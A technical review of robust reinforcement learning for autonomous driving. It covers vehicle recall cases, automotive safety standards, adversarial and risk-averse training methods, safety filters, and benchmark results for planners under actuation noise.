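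Recall records include many failures that last. In July 2025, Ford recalled 312,120 vehicles because of a fault in the electronic brake booster, which uses a motor to increase braking force. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains that a brief voltage drop and recovery can shut down the motor, even while a driver-assistance system is braking. The boost then stays off until the driver switches off the car and the module completes a sleep cycle. If 20 minutes of the journey remain, the fault affects 12,000 consecutive commands at 10 commands per second. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probability of a run that long is $10^{-12{,}000}$.

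The regulator is also investigating GM's braking system. NHTSA's *Electronic Brake Module Component Failure* (2026), opened on 21 August 2026, covers about 1.16 million vehicles and lists 745 reports, 22 of them involving crashes or fires. GM attributes some failures to a fractured spindle and says that brake assist remains available until the car stops, but some drivers reported losing it immediately. The affected models include the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, so its passengers could not press harder to compensate.

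Steering faults can last just as long. Honda recalled 635,808 vehicles in October 2026 because a division by zero could make the software switch off power steering, according to Motor1's *Honda Recalls More Than 635,000 Vehicles Over Potential Power Steering Failure*. Honda had described a calibration error with the same effect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025). In both cases, the software enters a failsafe mode meant for human drivers, who can still turn the wheels with more effort. A driving policy that steers through the power-steering motor might be unable to steer at all.

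A fault that blocks commands can also be permanent. InsideEVs reports that an incorrect calibration prevented adaptive cruise control from braking in 2,890 Chevrolet Equinox EVs. The PR-MDP would treat each missing brake command as an independent random event, although a single setting caused them all.

Assuming that failures are independent can also make them look too rare in other calculations. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. With the illustrative figures in their example, the car would miss a pedestrian in about 11 of every million encounters if the sensors failed independently. If heavy rain blinded all three sensors in just one encounter in 10,000 (an invented figure), the rain alone would cause about nine times as many misses.

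### Malfunctions and hazards without one

The car industry's safety standards divide these problems by cause. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from *functional insufficiencies*, where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The two action models instead divide disturbances by size and frequency.

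Problems in the same category under one division can therefore be in different categories under the other. A steering offset caused by a faulty part and the sluggishness caused by carrying four passengers both fit the NR-MDP, but only the offset is a malfunction. For sensors, Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and interference from the surroundings, such as fog, to ISO 21448. These sensor problems are all of the same kind for an action-robust policy, because they corrupt its observations rather than its actions.

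ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. The resulting Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that this rating can miss dangers that involve no malfunction. For example, a perception module that ISO 26262 treats as non-critical may fail to recognise an object even when all the hardware is working. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, as extending both standards to AI components.

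The boundary also depends on how the developer specifies the system. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 addresses potholes only if the specification requires the car to respond to them, for example by slowing down. Otherwise, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned. They also argue that the division works best with an attentive driver. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter prevents violent steering, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. Without an attentive driver, the components that detect and respond to danger must meet strict requirements for both faults and performance.

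In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident and names no failed part. If the car carried out its commands correctly, as the description suggests, the problem was the decision to continue, which training for disturbed actions would not directly address. Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict when and where its 3,791 affected vehicles could drive. In July, Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). That problem lies in perception and the response to it, so neither action model fits it.

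### Why α is not a failure rate

Werling and colleagues suggest one failure per 1,000 hours as an acceptable rate for their lane-keeping example. At ten commands a second, 1,000 hours contain 36 million steps, so the corresponding $\alpha$ is about $2.8\times10^{-8}$. Many robot experiments use 0.1, which is 3.6 million times as high.

The targets for random hardware failures are lower still. Engineers express them in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Texas Instruments (2020) lists limits of 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and 10 FIT for ASIL D. A rate of 10 FIT corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about $2.8\times10^{-13}$. These limits are targets rather than road measurements, and manufacturers compare them with a calculated estimate of how often random hardware failures cause hazards, according to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*.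 The limits also exclude design mistakes, such as a division by zero.

The Ford recall allows a rough comparison. Ford counted 37 warranty claims between 13 March and 26 June 2025. If every affected vehicle had been driven for an hour a day, this would be about one claim per 900,000 hours, or an $\alpha$ of $3\times10^{-11}$. The real rate was probably higher, because Ford was still building some of the vehicles and not every incident leads to a claim. Even a rate 100 times higher would give an $\alpha$ of only $3\times10^{-9}$.

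A policy trained with such a value would drive almost exactly like an ordinary one. In the parked-lorry example, passing closely earned one extra point, and a pass took 20 steps. With $\alpha=2.8\times10^{-8}$, the chance of a replacement during the pass is about one in 1.8 million, so the car would choose the wider line only if the penalty for a collision exceeded roughly 1.8 million points. A real collision may well be that much worse than losing a second or two. But the simulator would produce too few failures for the critic to learn much from them.

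A larger $\alpha$ makes failures common enough to learn from and, like a higher collision penalty, makes the policy more careful. $\alpha$ therefore sets the level of caution rather than estimating how often the car will fail. A large value can also make the policy far too cautious. At $\alpha=0.1$, the chance of at least one replacement during the 20-step pass is 88 per cent, so the policy would be trained as if almost every close pass went wrong.

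In the NR-MDP, $\alpha$ is the size of an error, so a developer could estimate it by measuring the difference between the commanded and actual wheel angles in normal driving. A failure rate in FIT can't be used for this estimate because it doesn't measure the size of errors.

### Adding faults to the model

A *fault variable* $f$ can represent failures that last. It is part of the state, with $f=0$ while the car obeys the agent and $f=1$ while the adversary has control. Let $p$ be the probability that a fault starts before the next step, and $q$ the probability that an existing one ends. The values then satisfy

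$$V(s,0)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,V(s',0)+p\,V(s',1)\big]\Big\},$$
$$V(s,1)=\min_b\Big\{r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\,V(s',0)+(1-q)\,V(s',1)\big]\Big\}.$$

A fault lasts $1/q$ steps on average. If $q=1-p$, a fault is equally likely at the next step whether or not there is one now, and the model becomes the ordinary PR-MDP with $\alpha=p$. The agent's and adversary's choices remain separate, so an optimal policy can still be deterministic.

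This variable lets the developer set the frequency and length of failures separately. For example, $p=0.001$ and $q=0.1$ produce a fault after about 100 seconds of normal driving that lasts one second on average. The frequency is still exaggerated for training, but the duration can be realistic. For a fault like Ford's, $q$ would be zero until the end of the journey. The second equation would then need a different form, because a car without brake boost can still brake weakly and steer. It would take the maximum over the actions that remain possible, so the agent could learn to drive the damaged car. A developer might instead hand control to a separate fallback.

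The agent has to know the value of $f$ to respond to it. Ford's vehicles already signal a boost failure with warning lights. Without a signal, the policy has to infer the fault from how the car responds. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier steps, can detect changes in dynamics.

A developer can also have the adversary replace actions for a fixed number of steps. If the adversary keeps control for ten steps, the state must include the number of steps left. For a steering actuator that sticks in one position, the state must also include that position. With 21 possible positions, each original state becomes 211 states, one healthy and 210 faulty (10 × 21). In the formula from Liu and colleagues, the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states, so a table-based learner would need 211 times as many episodes. A neural network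 would need only a few more inputs.

Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults into a test system, can show how driving software behaves under such failures. Possenti and colleagues describe three existing tools:

- AVFI introduces faults into sensor inputs, neural networks, hardware and software in the CARLA simulator.
- DriveFI searches industrial driving software for the faults with the greatest effect on safety, much like an adversary.
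- CarFASE also works in CARLA, and its developers demonstrated it on the OpenPilot driving system with altered brightness and speckled image noise.

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit labels each frame with the fault's type and severity, which a fault variable could contain. But their examples use recorded sensor data, so they do not show how a fault would change the car's later movements. Fault injection also cannot measure how often faults occur on the road, because the tester decides when to introduce them.

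Some faults occur only in certain situations, which a state-dependent probability $\alpha(s)$ can represent:

$$V(s)=\big(1-\alpha(s)\big)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha(s)\min_b Q(s,b).$$

The weights in each state still add up to one, so the convergence argument for the PR-MDP holds. GM's temporary loss of braking would have a high $\alpha(s)$ only in slow, sharp turns over bumps. With a constant $\alpha$, the agent can only reduce the damage from a replacement, but with $\alpha(s)$ it can also make replacements less likely by choosing a different route or speed. This makes mistakes in $\alpha(s)$ dangerous, because if the developer sets it too low for some situation, the agent may favour the place where the fault occurs.

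Tesla's 2025 recall of 376,241 cars shows how a policy could use such information. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025) describes an electrical fault that, if it occurs while the car is moving, triggers a warning but does not affect the steering. Once the car stops, it may lose power steering and have to set off without it. If the policy's state included the warning and $\alpha(s)$ were high for setting off again, the policy could keep driving until it reached a safe place to stop.

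## Preparing a driving policy for rare, severe disruptions

A learner can prepare only for the kinds of disruption it encounters in training, and severe ones are rare. If one simulated trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, there is a 90 per cent chance that the learner will have no crashes in its first 10,000 trips. Until it has had a crash, its action values are the same as if crashes were impossible, and raising the crash penalty does not change them.

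Seeing a few crashes in training may not prepare a policy to avoid them. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary training samples journeys at their natural frequency, so harmless ones dominate the average and a policy can score well despite an occasional disaster. A developer could train only on the lowest-scoring journeys, but would then have to simulate many more journeys than the policy learns from.

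Making random faults more frequent only partly prepares a policy for severe disruptions, because the faults tend to cancel out. In the driving experiments in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), forcing a crash took many deliberate actions in the same direction. If a random action is equally likely to steer left, straight or right, ten in a row will all steer right about once in 59,000 attempts, while an adversary that has learned there is a wall on the right can steer right every time.

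Random faults do more harm when vehicles have little room to maneuver. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes a simulated merge in which a random observation fault gave one vehicle a false position for another. The vehicle did not slow down, and they collided two time steps later. A replaced action in such a tight space could also cause a collision.

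### Making the objective averse to risk

A developer can also train a policy to maximise *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average reward over only a chosen share of the worst outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 trips on a fast line earn a reward of 10 and the other ten end in a crash with a reward of −100, while a slower line always earns 8.5. The fast line has the higher average, at 8.9, but its worst 5 per cent of trips average −12, so a learner that maximises CVaR at that level takes the slower line.

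This still depends on the sample containing crashes. There is a 37 per cent chance that 100 trips on the fast line include no crash, in which case the line looks perfect by either measure. Pan and colleagues raise this objection to methods that estimate risk by plain sampling. Their own method combines a risk-averse driver with an adversary that looks for failures.

They measure risk by disagreement. The driver's network has ten output branches, or heads, and each learns its own estimate $Q^k$ of the action values from a different random selection of the driver's experience. In training, the driver picks actions by the modified value

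$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q^k(s,a)\big],$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. If half the heads value a close pass at 14 and half at 4, the mean is 9 and the variance 25, which gives a modified value of 6.5. A wide pass that the heads value at 7 or 9 has a mean of only 8 but a variance of 1, so it scores 7.9 and the driver goes wide.

The penalty measures disagreement between heads, so it mostly deters actions whose consequences they have not yet learned. If ten heads have all been trained on plenty of crashes, their estimates may agree that a manoeuvre fails once in 100 attempts, and the penalty then vanishes while the danger remains. The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the values but quadruples their variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one reward function may be far too strong for another.

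### A risk-averse driver and a risk-seeking adversary

Pan and colleagues tested the method on a speedway in TORCS, a car racing simulator. The driving policy took four consecutive camera images as input and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. It received a small reward for speed along the road, which was reduced when the car drove at an angle or away from the centre, and a penalty of 2.5 for any step in which the car was damaged or stuck.

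The adversary had the same nine actions as the driver and received the negative of the driver's reward. Its own modified value *added* the variance term, which drew it towards actions whose outcomes its heads' predictions varied more on. It took full control for one step after every ten steps by the driver.

The adversary therefore chose about 9 per cent of the actions, much as in a PR-MDP with $\alpha=0.09$. But it followed a fixed schedule, so it could never act twice in a row. The driver's learning target adds the rewards from its own action and the adversary's action to the value of the state in which the driver regains control. The κ-operator, by contrast, can account for action replacements that never take place.

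The driver failed to earn any reward when the adversary joined at the start of training, so Pan and colleagues first trained the driver alone for 550,000 steps. They compared six versions, all based on deep Q-networks (DQN), a neural form of Q-learning. The table shows the penalty per episode for damage and getting stuck, with values closer to zero being better. In the disturbed tests, one action, either random or from a trained adversary, followed every ten driver actions.

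| Training | Undisturbed | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The risk term hardly helped a driver trained with random actions against the adversary, likely because random actions had seldom led the driver into situations where caution mattered. When combined with adversarial training, the risk term cut the penalty from 1.0 to 0.1.

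A car that stays stuck may be penalised repeatedly, so these figures are not crash counts. At 2.5 per penalised step, a score of −0.1 means one such step in about 25 episodes. Pan and colleagues call the figures "average best" values, so they probably overstate the performance of every version. The test adversary also acted on the same schedule as in training, and one that could act several times in a row would be harder to survive. During testing, the driver chose actions by the plain mean of its heads, so if the description is complete, the variance penalty affected only the experience it gathered in training.

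### How hostile the adversary should be

Ma and colleagues studied the same kind of contest, but with a weaker disturbance applied at every step. A simulated car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to a fifth of their maximum. This setup is closer to the NR-MDP than to a rare disruption, but the results are relevant to any training with an adversary.

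They compared two ways of solving the game. In Pinto and colleagues' method, each side trains against the other's latest policy. In *fictitious self-play*, each side trains against the average of the other's past behavior, which a second network learns to imitate. Averaging suits games where the adversary does best by being unpredictable, such as the earlier steering example, in which it pushes left or right at random.

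They also compared two adversaries. The purely hostile one received the negative of the driver's reward as its own. When trained against it, some drivers became too cautious to perform well, and others failed early and never recovered. The adversary also applied full-strength disturbances nearly all the time, so drivers learned to handle little else.

The *semi-competitive* adversary received a bonus of 3 for keeping its steering disturbance below the limit and another 3 for doing the same with acceleration. Ma and colleagues wanted it to cause failures with the smallest possible disturbance, but the published rewards suggest an even milder adversary. The driver earns at most about 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 per step while the car stays on the road. Forcing the car off the road gives the adversary at most 11 and ends the run. Unless it heavily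 discounts future rewards, it gains more by letting the car drive for another quarter of a second than by crashing it.

A mild adversary may be well suited to training a driving policy because it keeps the car in situations from which it can recover. The policy that combined fictitious self-play with the semi-competitive adversary always kept the car on the road, both under random disturbances concentrated near the limit and against a new adversary trained to defeat it. An ordinary policy also had no failures at first, but it got worse quickly as the new adversary improved.

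Ma and colleagues next limited how fast the car's steering could move, and then varied the distance between its axles. The same policy again failed less often than the ordinary one but earned a slightly lower reward. Most of the other robust versions did worse than the ordinary policy on both safety and reward. All of these tests took place in simulation, and one model approximated the steering of a real test vehicle.

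### Attacking only at critical moments

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limit how often the adversary may attack, so it must choose when to do so. Their method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), trains a policy to control a car's acceleration during a left turn across oncoming traffic. Each run lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in no more than five of them.

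At each step, the adversary observes the traffic, the acceleration the driver is about to choose and the number of attacks it has left. It decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration to induce. An optimiser then looks for a small change to the driver's observation that brings the driver's acceleration as close as possible to this target. The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and nothing for slowing the car down, so it gains nothing from an attack that doesn't help cause a collision.

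CARRL alters the driving policy's observations rather than its actions, and its defence depends on this. Training limits how much the policy's choices can differ between the true observation and the altered one, and the attack fails if the alteration doesn't change the policy's choice. This defence doesn't work against a failed brake, because the fault occurs after the policy has chosen an action.

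CARRL also stores attacked steps separately, since they make up at most a sixth of all steps, and draws half of each training batch from them. A developer using AR-DDPG could do the same with replaced actions without exaggerating how often they occur, because the replacement probability enters only through $\alpha$ in the critic's target.

The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the seven policies that Wei and colleagues tested, by the maximum permitted change to the observation. SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to the standard soft actor-critic algorithm. DARRL is an earlier robust method that trains against attacks at every step.

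| Policy | No attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Speed with no attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 17.83 | 12.67 | 10.00 | 12.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 96.33 | 68.00 | 48.17 | 38.67 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 81.67 | 48.17 | 42.17 | 34.83 | 12.73 |
| CARRL | 100 | 96.33 | 95.60 | 61.33 | 10.98 |

At the largest disturbance, CARRL completed 61.33 per cent of its turns but still crashed in nearly two out of five. SAC-Lag, the strongest alternative, completed 38.67 per cent. CARRL had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained against sparse attacks of this kind, while PPO and SAC-Lag had trained against none.

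A better test of the central idea is a version of CARRL trained with attacks at every step. It did worse than the original in undisturbed traffic and under sparse attacks. Even under continuous attacks, for which it had trained, it had a higher collision rate, though it completed slightly more turns, presumably because the original sometimes ran out of time without crashing.

### What caution costs

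A common objection to worst-case training is that it makes a car drive too cautiously. Without attacks, CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15 per cent slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s, although both completed every turn. The lower speed adds about 0.7 seconds over 50 metres. Many passengers would accept that delay at a busy junction, but a similar slowdown on every stretch of road would be harder to justify.

Slowness alone doesn't explain CARRL's robustness. Under the strongest attack, SAC-Lag averaged 11.42 m/s and CARRL 11.28, yet CARRL succeeded far more often.

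Robust training can also make a policy reckless. DARRL drove almost as fast as PPO in undisturbed traffic and crashed in 18 per cent of its turns. Wei and colleagues call policies trained under continuous attack overly aggressive and attribute this to a lack of ordinary driving in their training. In the lane-changing experiments, most robust versions earned less reward without being safer. The objection that robust training makes policies timid therefore seems right about some methods, but the best version in each study showed only a modest loss of performance. Developers have more reason to worry that robust training will reduce performance without improving safety.

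### When a fault does not go away

In a PR-MDP, the agent usually regains control at the next step. A lasting fault requires different preparation, as a stuck steering actuator shows. Suppose the steering sticks one degree to the right on a car with 3 metres between its axles, and the lane leaves 0.85 metres on each side. The policy can only brake, at 5 m/s². The car follows a gentle arc, and after $d$ metres it has drifted sideways by about

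$$\frac{\tan 1^\circ}{2\times 3}\,d^2\approx 0.0029\,d^2\ \text{metres}.$$

At 10 m/s, a car that starts braking 0.2 seconds after the fault stops within 12 metres and drifts 0.42 metres, so it stays in its lane. If it takes one second to react, it drifts 1.16 metres and leaves the lane. At 20 m/s, it drifts 4.65 metres even if it brakes at once. The car can stop in its lane only if its speed is below about 13 m/s when the fault occurs.

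*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the *inevitable failure set* as the states from which every available action leads to failure. Which states belong to it depends on the fault. A car travelling along a straight lane at 20 m/s is safe if its steering works. A one-degree steering error lasting one 0.1-second step moves the car about a centimetre sideways, and the next command corrects it. PR training on such errors therefore gives a policy no reason to slow down. Replacing actions with more violent ones may teach the policy to keep its distance from obstacles, but not how to stop a car that has lost its steering.

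The policy also has to detect the fault. A small steering offset is hard to detect because the measured signals stay smooth and within their normal ranges, according to *Active Fault-Tolerant Control for Steering Actuator Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*. At 10 m/s, a one-degree offset turns the car in the example by only 3.3 degrees per second, which a crosswind or a sloping road might also do. The study estimates the offset with an *observer*, an algorithm that estimates a hidden quantity by comparing the car's measured motion with a model's prediction. The controller can then steer the other way to compensate.

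Detecting a fault reliably takes time. A test that runs ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 runs would raise one every 100 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would stretch this to about three years if the errors were independent, but a car at 10 m/s would travel another two metres before reacting. Zheng and colleagues criticise much of the research on fallbacks for assuming that a car recognises a fault instantly. Real faults can develop gradually or look ambiguous, and the controller may respond late or switch back and forth between modes.

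### Driving a damaged or sliding car

*Fault-tolerant control* keeps a machine usable after part of it fails. Engineers usually design these controllers from a model of the damaged vehicle. For failed power steering, Zheng and colleagues describe a controller that plans a stop using only the remaining steering torque. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021), a survey, cites several designs for burst tyres, including one based on H-infinity control. *Event-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Wheel Driving Intelligent Vehicle System* notes that faults in the motors inside the wheels can weaken the response to each command. This resembles the loss of authority in the NR-MDP, but the weakness persists and a controller can learn its size.

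Learned fault tolerance has made progress on walking robots. *Meta reinforcement learning for robust quadruped locomotion under joint failures* reviews methods that train one policy across many fault conditions, some of which researchers have transferred to physical robots. In one method, the policy uses the robot's recent movements to adapt to a motor failure without any outside diagnosis of the fault. A driving policy could do the same if each simulated fault lasts long enough to affect the car's recent movements. Steering faults may be harder to compensate for, though, because most cars have only one steering system, whereas a four-legged robot can often shift the work of a failed joint to the others.

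In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) first trained a policy to race, during which it learned to drift, and then trained it further to return a sliding car to straight driving as quickly as possible. They tested it in simulation by starting the car from 294 states of lost control with different speeds, headings, rates of spin and sideslip angles.

| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 |
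|---|---|
| Path tracker that steers at constant speed | 38 |
| Model predictive control | 43 |
| Policy trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Policy trained only on racing | 95 |
| Policy trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

Training on more extreme starting states did not help. A recovery-only policy trained on a wider range of them made only 87 recoveries, and one that moved gradually to harder states made 92. Racing seems to have helped because it gave the policy long practice at controlling a car whose tyres are slipping. PR training gives little such practice if the adversary's interventions end in a crash or cause no skid.

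Ilie and colleagues also tested the combined policy on a physical one-tenth-scale car, with about 30 runs from each of three starting states. The policy recovered every time from the easiest state, compared with 70 per cent of the time for the path tracker. From the hardest state, it recovered half the time and the path tracker never did. The path tracker is a weak baseline, though, because it can't brake. The 37 per cent success rate in simulation is a poor guide to real accidents, because Ilie and colleagues widened the range of starting states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. The policy also needs working steering and drive, so it could help after a skid on ice but not if the steering fails.

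### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each command from the policy and changes it as little as possible to keep the car safe. One common type uses a function $B(s)$ that is positive in safe states, and solves

$$\min_u \|u-\pi(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(s')\ge(1-c)\,B(s),$$

where $s'$ is the predicted next state and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the car may approach danger. If $B$ is the number of metres to spare beyond the stopping distance and $c=0.1$, a car with 20 metres to spare may use up at most two of them in the next step. With two metres left, it may use only 20 centimetres.

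The filter checks each command before it reaches the actuators, so it can block a dangerous command from the policy. If a faulty actuator turns a safe command into a swerve, the filter can only react at the next step. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) reports that adding a layer of stability control made motion controllers more robust to faulty commands and outside disturbances, but the improvement was limited when the underlying controller was weak.

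The filter's prediction of $s'$ must also be accurate. Zheng and colleagues warn that both the policy and its filter can fail if the model leaves out an icy road. For known faults, a designer can include the failure in the prediction, as one group did for rudder failures in a model of a Boeing 747.

Filters can also interfere with training. If a filter corrects every mistake, the policy may never learn to avoid mistakes itself. In PR training, a filter that also screened the adversary's actions would remove the swerves that the critic has to learn from.

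### Redundancy and a controlled stop

When a car cannot safely finish its journey, the usual fallback is to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder. The manoeuvre has to be safe throughout, since stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous. It also has to work despite whatever has failed. For example, Zheng and colleagues cite a "blind" stop that relies only on wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors when a car has lost all external positioning.

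A controlled stop still requires working brakes and steering, which no training method can provide if the hardware fails. Mercedes-Benz therefore duplicates both in its Drive Pilot system. In the stuck-steering example, a second actuator that took over within 0.2 seconds would leave the car only about 5 centimetres off course at 20 m/s and pointing slightly to the right, and the policy could correct both errors. However, redundancy adds weight and cost, and the logic that selects between actuators can also fail.

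Some planners prepare for a disruption before it occurs. *Contingency model predictive control* plans for two or more possible futures at once, such as one where the road has grip and one where it is icy. Each plan must remain safe, and all of them must start with the same commands because it isn't yet clear which future will occur. A car approaching a possibly icy bend therefore slows early enough to get round it whether or not there is ice.

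A PR-trained policy also leaves a margin for error, but it learns to do so from many simulated failures instead of checking a specific escape route. A planner can check that the car could still stop if the steering stuck, but only if its model includes that fault. *CRRL* (2026) takes another approach, combining a learned policy with a separate rule-based module for recovery. Its reward discourages behaviour with a high estimated probability of failure.

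## Preparing a driving policy for continuous noise

A small steering error does little harm if the policy corrects it promptly, but otherwise the car carries it forward. The planners that Canevaro and colleagues tested command a steering rate, the speed at which the front wheels turn to one side. Suppose one such command comes out 0.3 radians per second too high for a tenth of a second. The wheels end up 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, too far to the left and stay there until another command turns them back. At 10 m/s, a car with 3 metres between its axles then turns at 0.1 radians per second, and after $t$ seconds it is off course by about

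$$\tfrac12\times 10\times 0.1\times t^2 = 0.5\,t^2\ \text{metres}.$$

The car would be half a metre off its line after one second and two metres off after two. If the policy commanded the steering angle directly, its next command would straighten the wheels, and the same error would leave the car half a centimetre off its line and pointing about 0.6 degrees away from it.

Drift can also take the car into situations that its policy handles badly. Human drivers rarely straddle a lane marking, so a policy trained only on recordings of them has few examples of how to recover from doing so. Its next decision may then take the car further out of its lane. Researchers call this compounding error, and it's one reason to train a policy in a simulator, where its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

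### Errors that cancel and errors that last

How far errors accumulate depends on how long they last. White noise draws a new error at every step, so a push to the left is as likely to meet a push to the right as another to the left. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise keeps most of the previous error and adds a little to it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta\,x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon_k.$$

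Here $x_k$ is the error at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\varepsilon_k$ is a new random number drawn at each step with a standard deviation of 1. The constant $\theta$ sets how fast the error returns to zero. Canevaro and colleagues use $\theta = 2$ per second, so an error fades over about half a second, or five steps at 10 Hz.

They use the same values of $\sigma$ for both kinds of noise, but the resulting errors differ in size. White noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In OU noise, each step shrinks the previous error by a factor of $1-\theta\Delta t$ and adds a random term with variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$, so the variance settles at about $\sigma^2/(2\theta)$. With $\theta = 2$, the OU error has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/2$, half that of the white noise.

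Although the OU errors are smaller, if nothing corrects them they eventually add up to a steering error about 1.6 times as large as white noise produces at ten steps per second, and 2.2 times as large at twenty.

Feedback changes this comparison. Suppose each error shifts the car sideways in proportion to the error's size, and the policy removes a fixed fraction of the car's offset at every step. The table gives the standard deviation of the offset at ten steps per second, in multiples of the shift that a single error of size $\sigma$ causes.

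| Share of offset corrected per step | White noise | OU noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

OU noise does more harm than white noise to a car that corrects slowly, because errors in the same direction accumulate faster than the policy removes them. A car that corrects half its offset at each step removes most of an error within a few steps, so the size of the errors matters more than their persistence, and white noise does more harm.

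The policy must also act often enough. If it decides every half second instead of every tenth of a second, five errors reach the car between corrections instead of one. Together they are about 2.2 times the size of a single error if they are independent, and five times if they are identical. Computing time limits how often a planner can decide. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 milliseconds per decision for its reinforcement learning planner and 237 for the slowest planner in the comparison. At 10 m/s, a car travels 14 centimetres in 14 milliseconds and 2.4 metres in 237.

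### Five planners under actuation noise

*Shift & Drift*, published in July 2026, compares five planners under both kinds of noise. Its main test uses 1,118 scenes, each 15 seconds long, from nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, distance from other vehicles, speed-limit compliance and comfort. A serious violation, such as an at-fault collision, reduces it to zero.

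The simulator adds noise to the acceleration and steering-rate commands at every step. At the low noise level, $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1 radians per second for steering. The middle level doubles both values and the high level triples them. Canevaro and colleagues intend these as standard stress tests, not as measurements of real hardware, although they compare the OU noise to crosswinds and misaligned wheels.

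PDM-Closed follows handwritten rules, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers. PLUTO also imitates them but refines its plans with rules. CaRL is the only one of the five planners trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores in non-reactive traffic, where other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The scores with noise are averages over three random seeds.

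| Planner | No noise | White, low | White, middle | White, high | OU, low | OU, middle | OU, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 93.31 | 92.23 | 88.40 | 93.19 | 92.39 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 90.92 | 87.21 | 76.46 | 88.49 | 80.05 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 90.39 | 79.77 | 67.87 | 87.76 | 72.08 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 87.22 | 77.52 | 63.40 | 84.31 | 68.03 | 52.90 |
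| PlanTF | 84.27 | 83.02 | 68.83 | 51.97 | 79.29 | 54.46 | 42.69 |

CaRL leads PDM-Closed by one point without noise and by almost 17 under high OU noise, so a test without noise would miss nearly all of this difference. High OU noise lowers CaRL's score by 7 per cent, PDM-Closed's by 24 per cent, and PlanTF's by about half.

Canevaro and colleagues repeated the test in reactive traffic, where a driver model controls the other vehicles. Across both kinds of traffic, OU noise produced a lower score than white noise with the same $\sigma$ in 29 of 30 comparisons, even though the OU errors were only about half as large. The effect of persistence is clearer when the errors are similar in size. OU noise at the middle level has about the same standard deviation as white noise at the low level, yet PlanTF scores 54.46 with the OU noise and 83.02 with the white noise. CaRL scores 92.39 and 93.31,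 respectively.

CaRL's scores at the high level have a standard deviation across seeds of 3.04 points under white noise and 4.89 under OU noise, so the 1.32-point difference between the two scores in the table may be due to chance. A difference that small would be consistent with the feedback table if the car corrects quickly, but Canevaro and colleagues did not measure how quickly each planner corrects its errors.

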